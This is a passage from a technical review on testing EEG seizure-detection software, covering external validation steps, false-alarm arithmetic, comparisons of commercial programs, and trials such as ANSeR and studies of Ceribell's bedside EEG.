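No study has separated the effects of seizure types and labels, which is hard to do. A network trained on Temple data has learned from annotators who looked only at the EEG and ignored most discharges under ten seconds. The experts in Denmark also had video and marked seizures that they could match to what the patient did. Some of the short seizures that most entries missed may be ones that Temple's annotators would have left unmarked, or they may be a kind that is rare in Temple's patients.

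Labels can also limit what a network learns about quiet periods. Sverrisson and Guðmundsson had less trust in the annotations of the Kvikna training recordings away from the marked seizures, so they kept only the hours that contained a seizure. This was reasonable and saved computing time, but the network never trained on the long uneventful stretches that make up most of a home recording. They still found that more varied training data improved performance, and adding such data is the most direct remedy for most of the causes above.

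### Running an external test

A developer who has written a claim like the one for the monitoring unit can test it as follows.

1. Choose at least two hospitals that supplied no training data and that match the intended use. They should differ from the training hospital, and preferably from each other, in amplifier and electrode routine.
2. Freeze the detector. Package the network, filters, threshold and clean-up rules together, give the package a version number, and write down the targets it must meet.
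3. Check for overlap. This means tracing the training data of every pre-trained component and asking whether any patient has been treated at both the training and the test hospital.
4. Take consecutive patients with their whole recordings, including patients who had no seizures. Agree beforehand on the reasons for leaving anyone out. "Too much artefact" is not an acceptable reason if the ward will use the detector on such recordings.
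5. Have at least three experts mark the seizures independently, without the detector's output, and keep each expert's marks.
6. Do a technical trial on a few recordings that will not be part of the test. Check the channel names and order, the units, the sampling rate and the hospital's filters. A file in millivolts that the software reads as microvolts will make every seizure vanish. In the challenge, one version of an entry called NE Illusion raised no alarms at all while its two sister versions raised 158 and 280 a day, which may have been a fault of this kind.
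7. Run the detector once. Someone other than the developer should hold the labels until the output is complete. If the software crashes on a recording, count its seizures as missed, as the challenge did.
8. Report sensitivity and false alarms per day for each hospital separately, with confidence intervals from resampling patients. Give the number of patients in whom the detector found nothing, and break the results down by age group and seizure length.
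9. Score the same frozen detector on the internal test patients with the same rules, and compare sensitivity and false alarms before comparing F1. If only F1 has fallen, the likely reason is that the new patients have fewer seizures.
10. If the detector fails and the developer changes it, the recordings become development data. The next version needs new patients, ideally from a hospital that hasn't been used yet.

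A group without a partner hospital can do part of this testing on the open SzCORE platform. According to Dan and colleagues, a developer publishes the detector as a Docker image and submits a short file describing it, and the platform runs and scores it automatically. The detector must work without an internet connection. The Danish recordings stay private, which keeps them out of training data. But a group can still tune its detector to these patients by submitting repeatedly and using the scores, so its paper should state how many versions it submitted.

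## Setting the alarm threshold and estimating the alarm burden

An external test measures a detector's sensitivity and false alarm rate, but ward staff also need to know how often the alarm will sound and how many of those alarms will be real. These last two numbers depend on the alarm threshold and the patients, and papers often leave readers to calculate them.

### From specificity to alarms

Suppose a paper reports 99% specificity for four-second windows. A day has 86,400 / 4 = 21,600 such windows, and nearly all of them contain no seizure, so the detector falsely marks about 216 windows per patient per day. If each one set off its own alarm, staff would hear an alarm about every seven minutes. The actual number of alarms is lower, because adjacent windows merge into one alarm and the clean-up rules remove others.

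The number of false alarms depends on whether the false windows are scattered or clustered. Suppose the software raises an alarm only after three positive windows in a row. If the 216 false windows fall at random among the day's 21,600, the expected number of false alarms is 21,600 × 0.01³, or about 0.02 a day. If they come from 18 spells of chewing that last 48 seconds each, the specificity is still 99%, but all 18 spells set off an alarm.

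In practice, false alarms are more like the chewing example. *Automated seizure detection in an EMU setting* (Reus, Visser and colleagues, 2022) found that most false detections by three commercial programs came from chewing, muscle activity, movement, a fast heartbeat or abnormal discharges between seizures. Most of these last longer than a few seconds.

*CG-MambaNet* (2026), a paper on seizure forecasting, recommends counting merged alarms because one brief artefact can trigger dozens of consecutive windows. But its false alarm rate leaves out the four hours before and after each seizure, when an alarm on a ward can still sound. A patient with three evenly spaced seizures a day would have no hours left to count.

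The false alarm rate also depends on which detections count as false. *Towards trustworthy seizure onset detection using workflow notes* (2023), a deep-learning study, counted a detection as false if it started too long after the seizure did. The SzCORE rules would accept many of those detections, so the same output would have a lower false alarm rate under them.

### Precision and seizure frequency

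Suppose a detector finds a share S of a patient's seizures, the patient has r seizures a day, and the detector raises F false alarms a day. The share of alarms that are real is then

precision = S × r / (S × r + F)

The table applies this formula to a detector with a sensitivity of 80%.

| Seizures per patient | Precision at 2 false alarms a day | Precision at 0.5 false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
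| 2.2 a day, as in the SzCORE challenge | 47% | 78% |
| 1 a day | 29% | 62% |
| 1 every four days | 9% | 29% |
| 1 a week | 5% | 19% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

For half of the alarms to be real, the detector can raise only S × r false alarms a day. With one seizure a week, that is 0.11 a day, or one every nine days.

LookAroundNet's published results follow the same pattern. Sverrisson and Guðmundsson report a precision of 70% on the Temple test patients, with 12.7 false alarms a day. On SeizeIT1, the detector raised only 1.7 false alarms a day, but its precision was 17% because seizures are about 60 times as frequent in the Temple recordings.

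A monitoring unit also admits many patients who have no seizures during their stay. Only 64 of the 286 recordings that Reus and colleagues analysed contained a seizure, so every alarm in the other 222 was false.

### What threshold, smoothing and minimum duration do

At each threshold, a detector has a sensitivity and a number of false alarms per day. Plotting these pairs for all thresholds gives a curve. Lowering the threshold finds more seizures but causes more false alarms, as happened across the versions of S4Seizure in the SzCORE challenge. A better network has a better curve, but changing the threshold only selects a different point on the same curve.

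Smoothing the detector's output and requiring a minimum duration also reduce false alarms but cause more missed seizures, mostly short ones. Suppose a detector recognises each four-second seizure window with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. The table compares raising an alarm after any positive window with raising one after three consecutive positive windows.

| Seizure length | Found, any positive window | Found, three in a row |
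|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 96% | 0% |
| 12 seconds | 99% | 51% |
| 20 seconds | over 99% | 72% |
| 60 seconds | over 99% | 99% |

Real windows are not independent, so the exact percentages will differ. The rule barely lowers the chance of detecting a one-minute seizure, but it makes an eight-second seizure impossible to detect. It also delays the earliest possible alarm from 4 to 12 seconds after onset.

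The window length can act as a hidden minimum seizure duration. LookAroundNet labels a 16-second segment as seizure only if more than half of it is seizure. Seizures shorter than eight seconds therefore never get a seizure label, and changing the alarm threshold doesn't solve this. About 15% of the seizures in the Temple test set are that short.

Very fast detection can come with low sensitivity and frequent false alarms. *Clinical translation of machine learning algorithms for seizure detection in scalp electroencephalography* (2024), a systematic review, cites a model with a delay of only 0.3 seconds that detected 42% of seizures and raised 5.8 false alarms a day.

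### Why the setting must be fixed before the test

A threshold of 0.85 does not correspond to any particular false alarm rate. The table shows LookAroundNet's results at that threshold on four test sets, for a single network and for an ensemble that averages the outputs of three networks.

| Test recordings | Single network: sensitivity | False alarms per day | Ensemble: sensitivity | False alarms per day |
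|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temple | 74% | 12.7 | 69% | 3.4 |
| Siena | 69% | 3.2 | 63% | 0.8 |
| SeizeIT1 | 59% | 1.7 | 49% | 0.4 |
| Kvikna (home) | 47% | 6.5 | 38% | 2.5 |

The single network's false alarm rate varied more than sevenfold between datasets. The ensemble raised far fewer false alarms but missed more seizures, partly because it counts a moment as seizure only if the average of three outputs passes 0.85. It was still better overall, with a higher F1 score for whole seizures on all four datasets.

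Dana and Ahmed showed that the false-alarm rate can exceed its target on new patients, although their system forecasts seizures instead of detecting them. They used data from other patients to choose a threshold meant to give at most one false alarm an hour. On the test patients, it gave 74% sensitivity with 1.24 false alarms an hour. When they used the test patients' own labels to find a threshold that kept the rate below one an hour, sensitivity fell to 61%. Reporting 74% sensitivity at the planned rate would therefore have overstated sensitivity by 13 percentage points.

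A developer can choose the setting as follows.

1. Agree on a budget with the ward. Thirty false alarms a day on ten beds is three per patient.
2. Choose the threshold, smoothing and minimum duration together, on continuous validation recordings that include patients without seizures. Keep the most sensitive combination within the budget.
3. Leave a margin. A developer who aimed for 2.4 false alarms a day on the validation patients could absorb an overshoot like Dana and Ahmed's and still stay within three.
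4. Fix the settings for the test, and publish the rest of the curve as a secondary result. If another point on it looks better, confirm it on new patients.

Hospitals can invalidate the chosen threshold and the estimated alarm burden by changing the detector's settings. Reus (2023) notes in the doctoral thesis *Automated spike and seizure detection* that version 14 of Persyst has adjustable settings for seizure detection, which version 13 lacked. A published false alarm rate for version 14 therefore applies only to the settings used in the study that reported it.

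### Comparisons of commercial software

Three studies have each compared commercial seizure-detection programs on a single set of patients. Koren, Hafner and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic analysis and comparison of commercial seizure‐detection software*, used recordings from 81 randomly chosen patients with epilepsy. Reus and colleagues used 8,771 hours of recordings from a Dutch monitoring unit. Koren, Colabrese and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic comparison of Commercial seizure detection Software*, used 6,826 hours of recordings from 80 patients with 912 seizures. They ran two newer programs at several sensitivity settings.

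| Study | Software | Seizures found | False alarms per patient per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koren and colleagues, 2021 | BESA 2.0 | 68% | 17 |
| | Encevis 1.7 | 78% | 5 |
| | Persyst 13 | 81% | 22 |
| Reus and colleagues, 2022 | BESA 2.0 | 43% | 2.4 |
| | Encevis 1.9.2 | 52% | 5.5 |
| | Persyst 14 | 56% | 1.7 |
| Koren and colleagues, 2025 | Encevis 2.0 | 81–89% | 12–22 |
| | Persyst 14 | 67–71% | 2–4 |

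BESA 2.0 produced 17 false alarms a day in one study and 2.4 in the other. Much of this difference probably comes from the studies' different methods. The 2021 figure is a mean, and it includes patients with up to 6.2 false alarms an hour. Reus and colleagues report the median across recordings, which a few very bad recordings hardly affect. They also counted false detections within 60 seconds of each other as one. The programs can be compared within each study, but not reliably between studies.

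Sensitivities were low in the Dutch study because 103 of the 249 seizures had no EEG pattern or one shorter than ten seconds, and no program found more than eight of these. Of the other 146 seizures, Persyst found 91%, Encevis 83% and BESA 69%. These figures may be somewhat high, because the experts checked only the seizures in the clinical report and the software's detections, not the rest of the EEG, so any seizure missed by both was not counted.

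Baumgartner and colleagues give sensitivities of 84–93% for recent versions. These match another of this Dutch study's results, the one for software combined with live observation, and include seizures that nurses or patients had already noticed. The programs alone found 43–56% of all seizures. Those figures, or the ones for longer seizures, are better benchmarks for unaided software.

Between the 2021 and 2025 studies, Encevis became more sensitive and raised more false alarms, while Persyst did the opposite. At their most sensitive settings, the two programs raise quite different numbers of false alarms for each extra seizure they detect. At 3.2 seizures a day, the average for patients in the 2025 study, moving Encevis from its lowest to its highest result adds about 0.27 detected seizures and ten false alarms a day. That is 37 false alarms per extra seizure detected, compared with about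 16 for Persyst.

The 2025 study is not fully independent. One of its co-authors, Tilmann Kluge, is the contact person for AIT, the maker of Encevis, in the FDA clearance letter reproduced in Innolitics' *encevis (2.1)* (2024). Both products have also changed since. AIT released a version in 2025 that it says can detect seizures in children and adolescents, and Persyst has reached version 15.

Encevis performed less well in Georgia. Tsereteli, Okujava and colleagues (2024), in *The ENCEVIS algorithm in the EMU and the factors affecting its performance*, ran version 1.7 live on a monitoring unit. It marked 344 events, including 58 of the 112 seizures that experts had found, for a sensitivity of 52% and a precision of 17%. False alarms averaged 0.35 an hour, or about eight a day, compared with five a day in the 2021 study of the same version. Tsereteli and colleagues counted false alarms only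 in the 43 recordings that contained seizures, so the rate in the other 212 recordings they had selected is unknown.

These results are better evidence about the products a hospital can buy than about deep learning. Reus writes in her thesis that most commercial packages use neural networks, but a neural network need not be deep. Tsereteli and colleagues describe Encevis 1.7 as comparing hand-designed measurements, such as rhythm, amplitude and heart rate, with a baseline. The regulator's summary lists the seizure detection in version 2.1 as an AI model without specifying what kind. The results for LookAroundNet and S4Seizure concern deep learning, but they come from stored recordings.

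### A ward with ten beds

The next table applies the 2025 rates to ten occupied beds. It assumes 3.2 seizures per patient per day, as in that study, and that each program's highest sensitivity goes with its highest false alarm rate.

| Software and setting | Seizures found per day | Seizures missed per day | False alarms per day | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persyst 14, least sensitive | 22 | 10 | 20 | 72 minutes |
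| Persyst 14, most sensitive | 23 | 9 | 40 | 36 minutes |
| Encevis 2.0, least sensitive | 26 | 6 | 120 | 12 minutes |
| Encevis 2.0, most sensitive | 29 | 3 | 220 | 7 minutes |

If a nurse needs three minutes to check each false alarm, this takes one, two, six and eleven hours of nursing time a day at the four settings. About half of the alarms are real at the first setting, and about one in nine at the last. If only five of the ten patients have seizures, the number of real alarms halves, while the number of false ones probably stays about the same.

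In the example with 99% specificity, the unprocessed output would be far worse, with up to 2,160 false alarms a day on ten beds, or one every 40 seconds. Some published networks are not much better. EEGWaveNet's 140 false alarms a day on the Siena adults would mean 1,400 a day on this ward. Mohammadi and Zarei expect staff to switch off a detector that produces so many false alarms.

A large share of false alarms can also come from a few patients, which an average doesn't show. In the 2021 study, Persyst 13 raised between 0.04 and 6.5 false alarms an hour, depending on the patient. One patient at the upper end would add 156 alarms a day. In Georgia, three of the 43 recordings produced about half of the false alarms. Sverrisson and Guðmundsson found the same pattern in home recordings, where false alarms often came in clusters after an electrode had worked loose. Fixing the electrode, or having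 the software recognise the fault, therefore does more to reduce false alarms than raising the threshold for everyone. Persyst's release notes for version 15 describe a feature that detects disconnected electrodes and flattens the affected channels.

False alarms may also cluster at certain times of day. *Temporal Divergence of True and False Alarms in Pediatric Nocturnal Seizure Monitoring* covers 2,876 alarms from 65 children wearing NightWatch, a bracelet that does not record EEG. Thirty percent of the false alarms came between six and nine in the morning, though those hours made up only 21% of the monitored period. The researchers suggest a different threshold for those hours. An EEG detector might have a similar problem at breakfast, when patients are chewing.

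### Whether an alarm brings a nurse sooner

A study at SEIN, a Dutch epilepsy centre, compared detectors with ward staff. According to CURE Epilepsy's *Improving Staff Response to Seizures on the Epilepsy Monitoring Unit* (2018), the researchers ran Encevis and BESA retrospectively on recordings of 188 seizures, at most two per patient.

| | Seizures responded to or detected | Median delay | Share of the 62 seizures missed by staff |
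|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 67% | 31 seconds | |
| Encevis | 67% | 10 seconds | 66% |
| BESA | 65% | 14 seconds | 39% |

The software found about as many seizures as the staff did, but partly different ones. Staff and Encevis together would have caught about 89% of the seizures, and staff and BESA about 80%. After the researchers allowed for the time a nurse needs to walk to the patient, both programs were faster than the staff in 65% of the seizures they detected. The median false alarm rates were 4.9 a day for Encevis and 2.1 for BESA. *Using seizure detection algorithms in the Epilepsy Monitoring Unit* (Rommens, 2017), an earlier thesis on the project, reports that 19% of staff responses took more than a minute.

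No alarm sounded during this study, so it shows how early the software could have alerted a nurse, but not whether the nurse would have come. The closest evidence on that is discouraging and comes from *Yield of conventional and automated seizure detection methods* (Kamitaki, Yum and colleagues, 2019), a review of 38 admissions to a unit where Persyst did sound alarms. Persyst detected 76% of the seizures visible in the EEG and raised a false alarm about every seven hours. The nurses' time to the bedside did not differ by type of alarm.

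That study was small and retrospective. The software may still be useful when patients cannot call for help. Patients pressed the alarm button in 9% of the seizures that impaired awareness or became convulsive, while Persyst detected 87% of them. Nurses failed to recognise 11% of all seizures, and most of the ones they missed were focal seizures with impaired awareness.

Delays in the software itself can eliminate the advantage. The regulator's summary for Encevis 2.1 warns that notifications may appear up to several minutes after a seizure begins and cannot replace live monitoring by a trained expert.

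### Alarm fatigue and tolerable rates

Alarm fatigue is the tendency of staff to ignore, silence or respond slowly to alarms after too many false ones. Most measurements of it come from intensive care and concern alarms of all kinds. *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units*, a Polish study, cites 150 to 400 alarms per patient per shift, of which 5–13% lead to any clinical action. In a survey cited in *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue can lead staff to silence or ignore alarms, and 81% blamed the fatigue on the number of false alarms.

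On such a ward, a seizure detector with four false alarms a day adds only one or two per shift. That count alone is a poor measure of the extra burden, because each seizure alarm takes longer to check. Someone has to look at the EEG and the patient. We also can't determine from the intensive-care figures the rate at which nurses on a monitoring unit stop responding to seizure alarms.

There is no agreed limit for false alarms. *Explainable AI-Enhanced Ensemble Protocol Using Gradient-Boosted Models for Zero-False-Alarm Seizure Detection*, on a detector that does not use deep learning, describes 0.5 a day as a consensus, but other researchers accept more. *Minimizing artifact-induced false-alarms for seizure detection in wearable EEG devices*, also on an older type of method, sets the limit for patients at one a day. Reus and colleagues considered 1.7 and 2.4 a day acceptable on their unit,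 and the SEIN researchers thought even 4.9 feasible. On a ten-bed unit, these limits would allow between five and 49 false alarms a day. All of them are judgements, and none comes from an experiment that varied the rate and measured how staff responded.

Trust depends on more than the alarm rate. Reus, Visser and colleagues (2023), in *Automated spike and seizure detection*, interviewed 22 technicians, neurologists and physician assistants at SEIN about using software to review EEGs. The main obstacle to using it was lack of trust, especially in seizure detection. Technicians also worried about false positives and about losing their reading skills or their jobs. Everyone asked was willing to try the software, and most technicians thought that trust could grow with use.

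### The case for many false alarms in offline review

When a doctor reads the EEG afterwards, a false alarm disturbs nobody and only takes time to dismiss. At 20 seconds each, 22 false marks a day take about seven minutes. Reading a full day of EEG takes one to two hours, according to Baumgartner's review, so the software would save time as long as it produced fewer than roughly 180 to 360 marks a day. Encevis 2.0 at its most sensitive setting is a reasonable choice for this use, although the same setting would be hard to tolerate on the ten-bed ward, where it would produce 220 false alarms a day.

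Researchers who record for months at a time depend on this trade. Baumgartner and colleagues describe a deep network that, on EEG from electrodes under the skin, found 86% of seizures with 2.4 false alarms a day and cut the data to review by 99.6%. In a planned trial, *Real world testing and cost‐effectiveness analysis of subcutaneous EEG (REAL‐ASE)*, another deep network will screen such recordings. In nine patients, that network had a sensitivity of 89% and 5.5 false alarms a day, or about 39 per patient per week. Technicians will remove suspected false alarms before the treating doctor gets a weekly report.

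This argument holds only if the reader can safely skip everything the software leaves unmarked. In the Dutch comparison, the programs missed nearly all the short seizures. Reus and colleagues therefore advise a full visual reading for people with an intellectual disability and a history of tonic seizures, which are brief stiffenings that staff also often missed. For other patients, Reus proposes a compromise in her thesis, in which a technician reads an hour of waking EEG, an hour of sleep, the half hour after waking and every event that the patient or nurses marked, and then checks the software's detections for the whole recording.

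Readers may also accept false marks, so a hospital should measure more than time saved. *Artificial intelligence for automated detection of interictal epileptiform discharges*, a review of software that finds spikes between seizures, recommends recording how many marks readers see per hour, how many they accept or reject, how long the review takes and which important events they miss.

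## Testing the detector at the bedside

A test on stored recordings has no readers using the software and no alarm that sounds, so it can't measure how many of the detector's marks readers accept or how quickly nurses respond. It also can't show whether staff notice the alarm, reach the patient sooner, give the right treatment, or come to rely on the detector and watch the EEG less.

Much of a detector's benefit can be lost between the alarm and the response at the bedside. Suppose it raises an alarm for 80% of seizures, and nurses notice 90% of the alarms, reach the bed during the seizure in 70% of those cases, and do something useful in 80% of those. Then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 40%, of seizures get useful help, and staff would have caught some of those without the detector.

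The Algorithm for Neonatal Seizure Recognition (ANSeR), a detector for newborns, shows how wrong a retrospective forecast can be. *Validation of an automated seizure detection algorithm for term neonates* compared ANSeR's output on stored recordings with the seizure drugs that doctors had given. Of 78 doses given during EEG monitoring, 25 followed 90 minutes without a seizure. The detector had marked a seizure before only six of those 25, so the paper estimated that the detector could cut such doses by 76%. That figure assumes that doctors would withhold a drug whenever the detector had marked no seizure. *A machine-learning algorithm for neonatal seizure recognition* (Pavel, Rennie and colleagues, 2020) tested the detector live, and the babies monitored with it were, if anything, slightly more likely to get a drug they didn't need.

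### From a silent run to a randomised trial

| Stage | Who sees the output | What the stage can show |
|---|---|---|
| Silent run | The study team only | Whether the software works on the hospital's live signal, and how often it would sound |
| Prospective accuracy study | The study team, and sometimes the staff | Sensitivity, false alarms and delay in patients enrolled in advance, with fixed settings |
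| Randomised trial | Staff caring for a randomly chosen half of the patients | Whether the detector changes care or patients' health |

In a silent run, the detector processes the live EEG, but the people treating the patient don't see its output. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such studies across all of medicine from 2015 to 2025, and no formal guidelines for conducting them. Most reported technical measures such as precision. Far fewer checked the output against what had happened to the patients, which for a seizure detector means having experts mark the seizures on the EEG.

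A silent run mainly finds technical faults, such as dropped connections, missing channels or late alarms. *High Time for Pathology AI*, on software that reads tissue slides, notes that silent use can test reliability and speed but can't directly show whether the software saves staff time. A simple check for an EEG detector is to rerun it on the stored recording of the same hours and compare the outputs. If they differ, the live system has probably lost data, or the offline version has used data that wasn't yet available live, for example by rescaling each channel by its average over the whole file.

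The silent run is also a good time to record how quickly staff respond to seizures without the detector's alarms, because a later trial needs that baseline. *AI as an intervention* recommends measuring something during the silent run that is linked to the outcome the hospital cares about. For a bedside alarm, that could be the time from when the alarm would have sounded to when a nurse arrived.

A month is a reasonable minimum length for a bedside test in which the detector's output is hidden. A full ten-bed monitoring unit with four-day stays sees 80 patients in 32 days. If a quarter of them have seizures, the unit records 20 patients with seizures, the number that a phase 3 study requires. The hospital also has to decide beforehand what the study team should do if the hidden output shows a long seizure that nobody is treating.

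A prospective accuracy study tests the detector on patients enrolled for that purpose, and experts mark the seizures without seeing its output. ELITE, a study of newborns in Brisbane, is one example. According to ANZCTR's *Electroencephalography in the Neonate* (2023), an entry in the Australian and New Zealand trial registry, each baby has up to four hours of EEG on a commercial machine and up to four hours on a wireless one the size of a credit card. Clinicians can't see the EEG, and paediatric neurologists read it later. The study will measure accuracy, but it has no randomised comparison and can't show any effect on care.

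ELITE has posted no results. It enrolled its first baby in September 2024 and had four of a planned 40 by the entry's last update in February 2025. At that pace, recruitment would take more than four years.

In a randomised trial, both groups should get the same EEG monitoring, so that the only difference is the detector. Staff will know which patients have it, so people who don't know should judge the outcomes. Running the detector silently in the control group is also worthwhile, because researchers can then compare how many of its missed seizures the staff recognised in each group. If staff with the detector recognised fewer, they had probably come to rely on it. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 paper on evaluating medical AI, calls this automation bias and warns that diagnostic accuracy alone doesn't reveal it.

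### How ANSeR was built and first tested

ANSeR uses a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that learns a boundary between two groups, rather than deep learning. It divides the EEG into eight-second windows and calculates 55 hand-designed measurements for each channel, such as the power in each frequency band and the number of peaks. The support vector machine then converts these measurements into a seizure probability.

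Its developers at University College Cork first tested it on 17 babies with seizures, leaving one baby out at a time. They then changed it to handle long artefacts better and tested it in the same way on 38 babies, and on 51 others it had not been trained on. All of them came from one Cork hospital. The 2016 validation added a second hospital, in London, and used 4,060 hours of unedited EEG from 70 babies, half of whom had seizures. The expert who marked these recordings had not marked the training data.

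At a threshold of 0.5, the detector found 52.6% of the seizures in the median baby and gave 0.04 false alarms an hour, or about one a day. At 0.3, it found 75% and gave about nine false alarms a day. Pavel and colleagues chose 0.5 for the trial because they feared that more false alarms would lead staff to lose confidence in the detector and silence it.

The validation also gave reason to doubt that ANSeR would help staff decide *which* babies had seizures. At a threshold of 0.5, it marked at least one seizure in 54 of the 70 babies, so it falsely flagged at least 19 of the 35 without seizures. Even at 0.8, the best threshold for this purpose, it correctly identified 30 of the 35 babies with seizures and 31 of the 35 without. Judged by which babies they had treated, the doctors correctly identified 33 with seizures and 30 without.

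### The ANSeR trial

The trial took place in eight neonatal intensive care units in Ireland, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK from February 2015 to February 2017. The researchers randomly assigned 264 newborns who had seizures or were at high risk of them, and analysed 258. All the babies had continuous EEG from nine electrodes. In the detector group, a laptop beside the cot also showed a live trend of the seizure probability and sounded an alarm when the probability passed 0.5. The researchers trained the staff to use the system but gave no instructions on treatment.

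Every hour, staff recorded on a form whether they had recognised a seizure. Two experts later marked seizures on the EEG without knowing which group a baby was in, and a seizure counted only if their marks overlapped for at least 30 seconds. A "seizure hour" was an hour with at least one such seizure. Staff were counted as recognising it if they had recorded a seizure on the form or given an antiseizure drug in that hour or the next.

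| | With the detector (95% interval) | Without it (95% interval) | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure hours that staff recognised | 177 of 268, 66.0% (53.8–77.3) | 177 of 391, 45.3% (34.5–58.3) | 20.8 (3.6 to 37.1) |
| Infants with seizures whom staff identified | 26 of 32, 81.3% (66.7–93.3) | 34 of 38, 89.5% (78.4–97.5) | −8.2 (−25.0 to 7.7) |
| Infants without seizures whom staff judged correctly | 81 of 96, 84.4% (76.9–91.0) | 82 of 92, 89.1% (82.5–94.7) | −4.8 (−14.1 to 4.6) |
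| False identifications, as a share of all infants whom staff identified | 15 of 41, 36.6% (22.7–52.1) | 10 of 44, 22.7% (11.6–35.9) | 13.9 (−5.2 to 32.7) |

Staff with the detector recognised more of the seizure hours, and the confidence interval for the gain excludes zero. The measured gain was smaller than the 25 percentage points the researchers had planned the trial to detect. The true gain could be less than four points or as much as 37.

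Staff recognised 177 seizure hours in each group, but the percentages differ because the control infants had 123 more seizure hours. With so few infants having seizures, a handful with very long seizure periods can shift the total a lot, and the wide interval reflects this. The alarms may also have led to earlier treatment, which shortened the seizures. Median total seizure time among infants with seizures was 32 minutes with the detector and 47 without, but that difference could easily be chance (−37.8 to 15.9 minutes).

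The lack of blinding matters more for this result than for the others. An alarm can remind a busy nurse to fill in the form for that hour, so part of the gain may come from better record-keeping. Pavel and colleagues also counted drug treatment as recognizing a seizure, partly because they knew that staff often had no time for the form. This doesn't rule out the problem, because a seizure that control-group staff noticed but neither recorded nor treated still counted as missed.

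The detector did not help staff identify which infants had seizures. The differences in the last three rows of the table all favour the control group, although each could be due to chance. Pavel and colleagues point out that the units were experienced in reading EEG, and staff without the detector already identified nearly nine in ten of the infants with seizures, which left little room for improvement. In the detector group, staff missed six infants with seizures, all of whom had 40 minutes of seizure or less. The algorithm raised no alarm for two of them, which implies that staff recorded no seizure in the other four despite an alarm.

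#### The weekend result

Pavel and colleagues compared weekdays with weekends after seeing the data. On weekdays, staff recognised 63.5% of seizure hours with the detector and 46.8% without it, a difference of 16.6 points (0.1 to 32.3). At weekends, they recognised 73.2% with it and 36.7% without it, a difference of 36.6 points (4.4 to 64.3). The weekend difference exceeded the 25-point target, and the researchers suggest that the detector helps more when fewer EEG experts are on duty.

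That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The weekend figures come from 13 infants with the detector and 10 without. The researchers also compared day and night shifts and found no such effect, although experts are also scarce at night. The test for a difference between weekdays and weekends gave p = 0.038, which is above the 0.025 threshold that a simple correction for two comparisons would set. The explanation needs its own trial in units with little EEG expertise.

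#### Whether the detector was safe

Pavel and colleagues conclude that ANSeR "is safe", mainly because they found no significant increase in inappropriate medication, which they define as a seizure drug given with no confirmed seizure in that hour or the hour before. Among infants with seizures, 12 of 32 (37.5%) received at least one such dose with the detector and 12 of 38 (31.6%) without it, a difference of 5.9 percentage points with an interval from −14.0 to 26.3. This result is too uncertain to establish safety, since the detector might prevent inappropriate medication in one infant in seven or cause it in one in four.

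The figures for infants without seizures are more worrying, and the abstract leaves them out. Ten of 96 (10.4%) received an inappropriate drug with the detector and four of 92 (4.3%) without it, a difference of 6.1 percentage points (−0.3 to 13.5). The interval only just includes zero. Across all infants, 22 of 128 (17%) received an inappropriate drug with the detector and 16 of 130 (12%) without it.

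To show that a detector is safe in this respect, researchers would need a non-inferiority test. If the margin were ten percentage points among infants with seizures and the true rate were 32% in both groups, they would need about 340 infants with seizures in each group for an 80% chance of success. Since 27% of the infants in the ANSeR trial had seizures, researchers would have to enroll about 2,500 newborns in total.

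### Newborn studies since ANSeR

*Acute symptomatic seizures in newborns*, a 2024 review, lists ANSeR as the only published multicentre randomised trial of automated seizure detection in newborns. The registry entry that Syfrah (2021) reproduces describes a larger trial in China, with 1,000 newborns at three hospitals. Its primary outcome is inappropriate medication, and its secondary outcomes include deaths and development at six months. If the rate of inappropriate medication without the detector is 12%, as in the ANSeR trial, 500 infants per group would give a nearly 80% chance of showing a fall to 7%.

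That trial was due to finish in March 2024, but its entry was last updated in April 2023 and lists its status as unknown. A related study by the same sponsor, Children's Hospital of Fudan University, was withdrawn. *AI-assisted cEEG Diagnosis of Neonatal Seizures in Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* attributes the withdrawal to "the other study" having reached its planned sample. If that means the 1,000-infant trial, the data exist but are still unpublished. The trial's detector is a gradient-boosted model, which combines many small decision trees, so the result wouldn't settle the question for deep learning either.

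### Bedside EEG in intensive care

Recent work in adult intensive care mostly concerns headsets with few electrodes, which a nurse can fit in minutes. Ceribell sells a ten-electrode headband with detection software called Clarity. According to *Point-of-Care EEG for Non-Convulsive Seizure and Status Epilepticus*, a 2026 review, Clarity calculates the share of ten-second segments in the last five minutes that contain seizure activity and alerts staff when it exceeds 90%. The review describes the recordings used to train Clarity but not the type of model.

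The review cites a retrospective study of 1,340 recordings in which Clarity detected status epilepticus with 96.0% sensitivity and 94.8% specificity. When it raised no alert, it was right 99.9% of the time. These figures imply that only about 2% of the patients had status epilepticus, so roughly seven in ten alerts would have been false. Whether false alerts are harmful depends on what doctors do next. Calling a neurologist does little harm, but giving a strong sedative can mean putting the patient on a ventilator.

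Some prospective evidence on treatment comes from *From prehospital care to the emergency department* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of four cohort studies with 298 patients. Rapid bedside EEG lowered the share of patients given unnecessary seizure drugs by 26 percentage points (interval 2 to 50), though results differed widely between studies. Luo and colleagues caution that nobody can separate the software's effect from the effect of getting an EEG sooner. Conventional EEG took a median of about four hours to start and the rapid systems about one, and they attribute the faster start mainly to the hardware.

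The same problem affects the best-known outcome figures for Ceribell. *Ceribell's AI EEG system reduces stay in ICU, study finds* (Philpott, 2024) reports that patients monitored with Ceribell's system had a median intensive-care stay 4.1 days shorter than patients with conventional EEG, and that the share leaving hospital with a poor disability score was 18 percentage points lower. The researchers reviewed past records of 283 patients and matched patients with similar characteristics across the two groups. Of the 283, 221 had Ceribell and 62 had conventional EEG (Meglio, 2024).

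Matching can only balance factors that the records contain. A hospital that owns a rapid headset may also have better-organised emergency care, and doctors may choose conventional EEG for more complicated patients. Ceribell's own *SAFER-EEG Trial* reports that Ceribell patients had their first EEG 5.9 hours after arrival, compared with 25.3 hours for the others. Even if the benefit is real, having an EEG 19 hours earlier could explain it without the detector.

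Ceribell (2026) also reports in a newsletter that each additional hour of seizure activity measured by Clarity was associated with 1.98 times the odds of a poor outcome at discharge. For a patient with a 50% risk, that corresponds to a risk of about 66%. This association suggests that Clarity measures something clinically important, but it doesn't show that finding the seizures helps, because a more severely injured brain may both have more seizures and recover less well.

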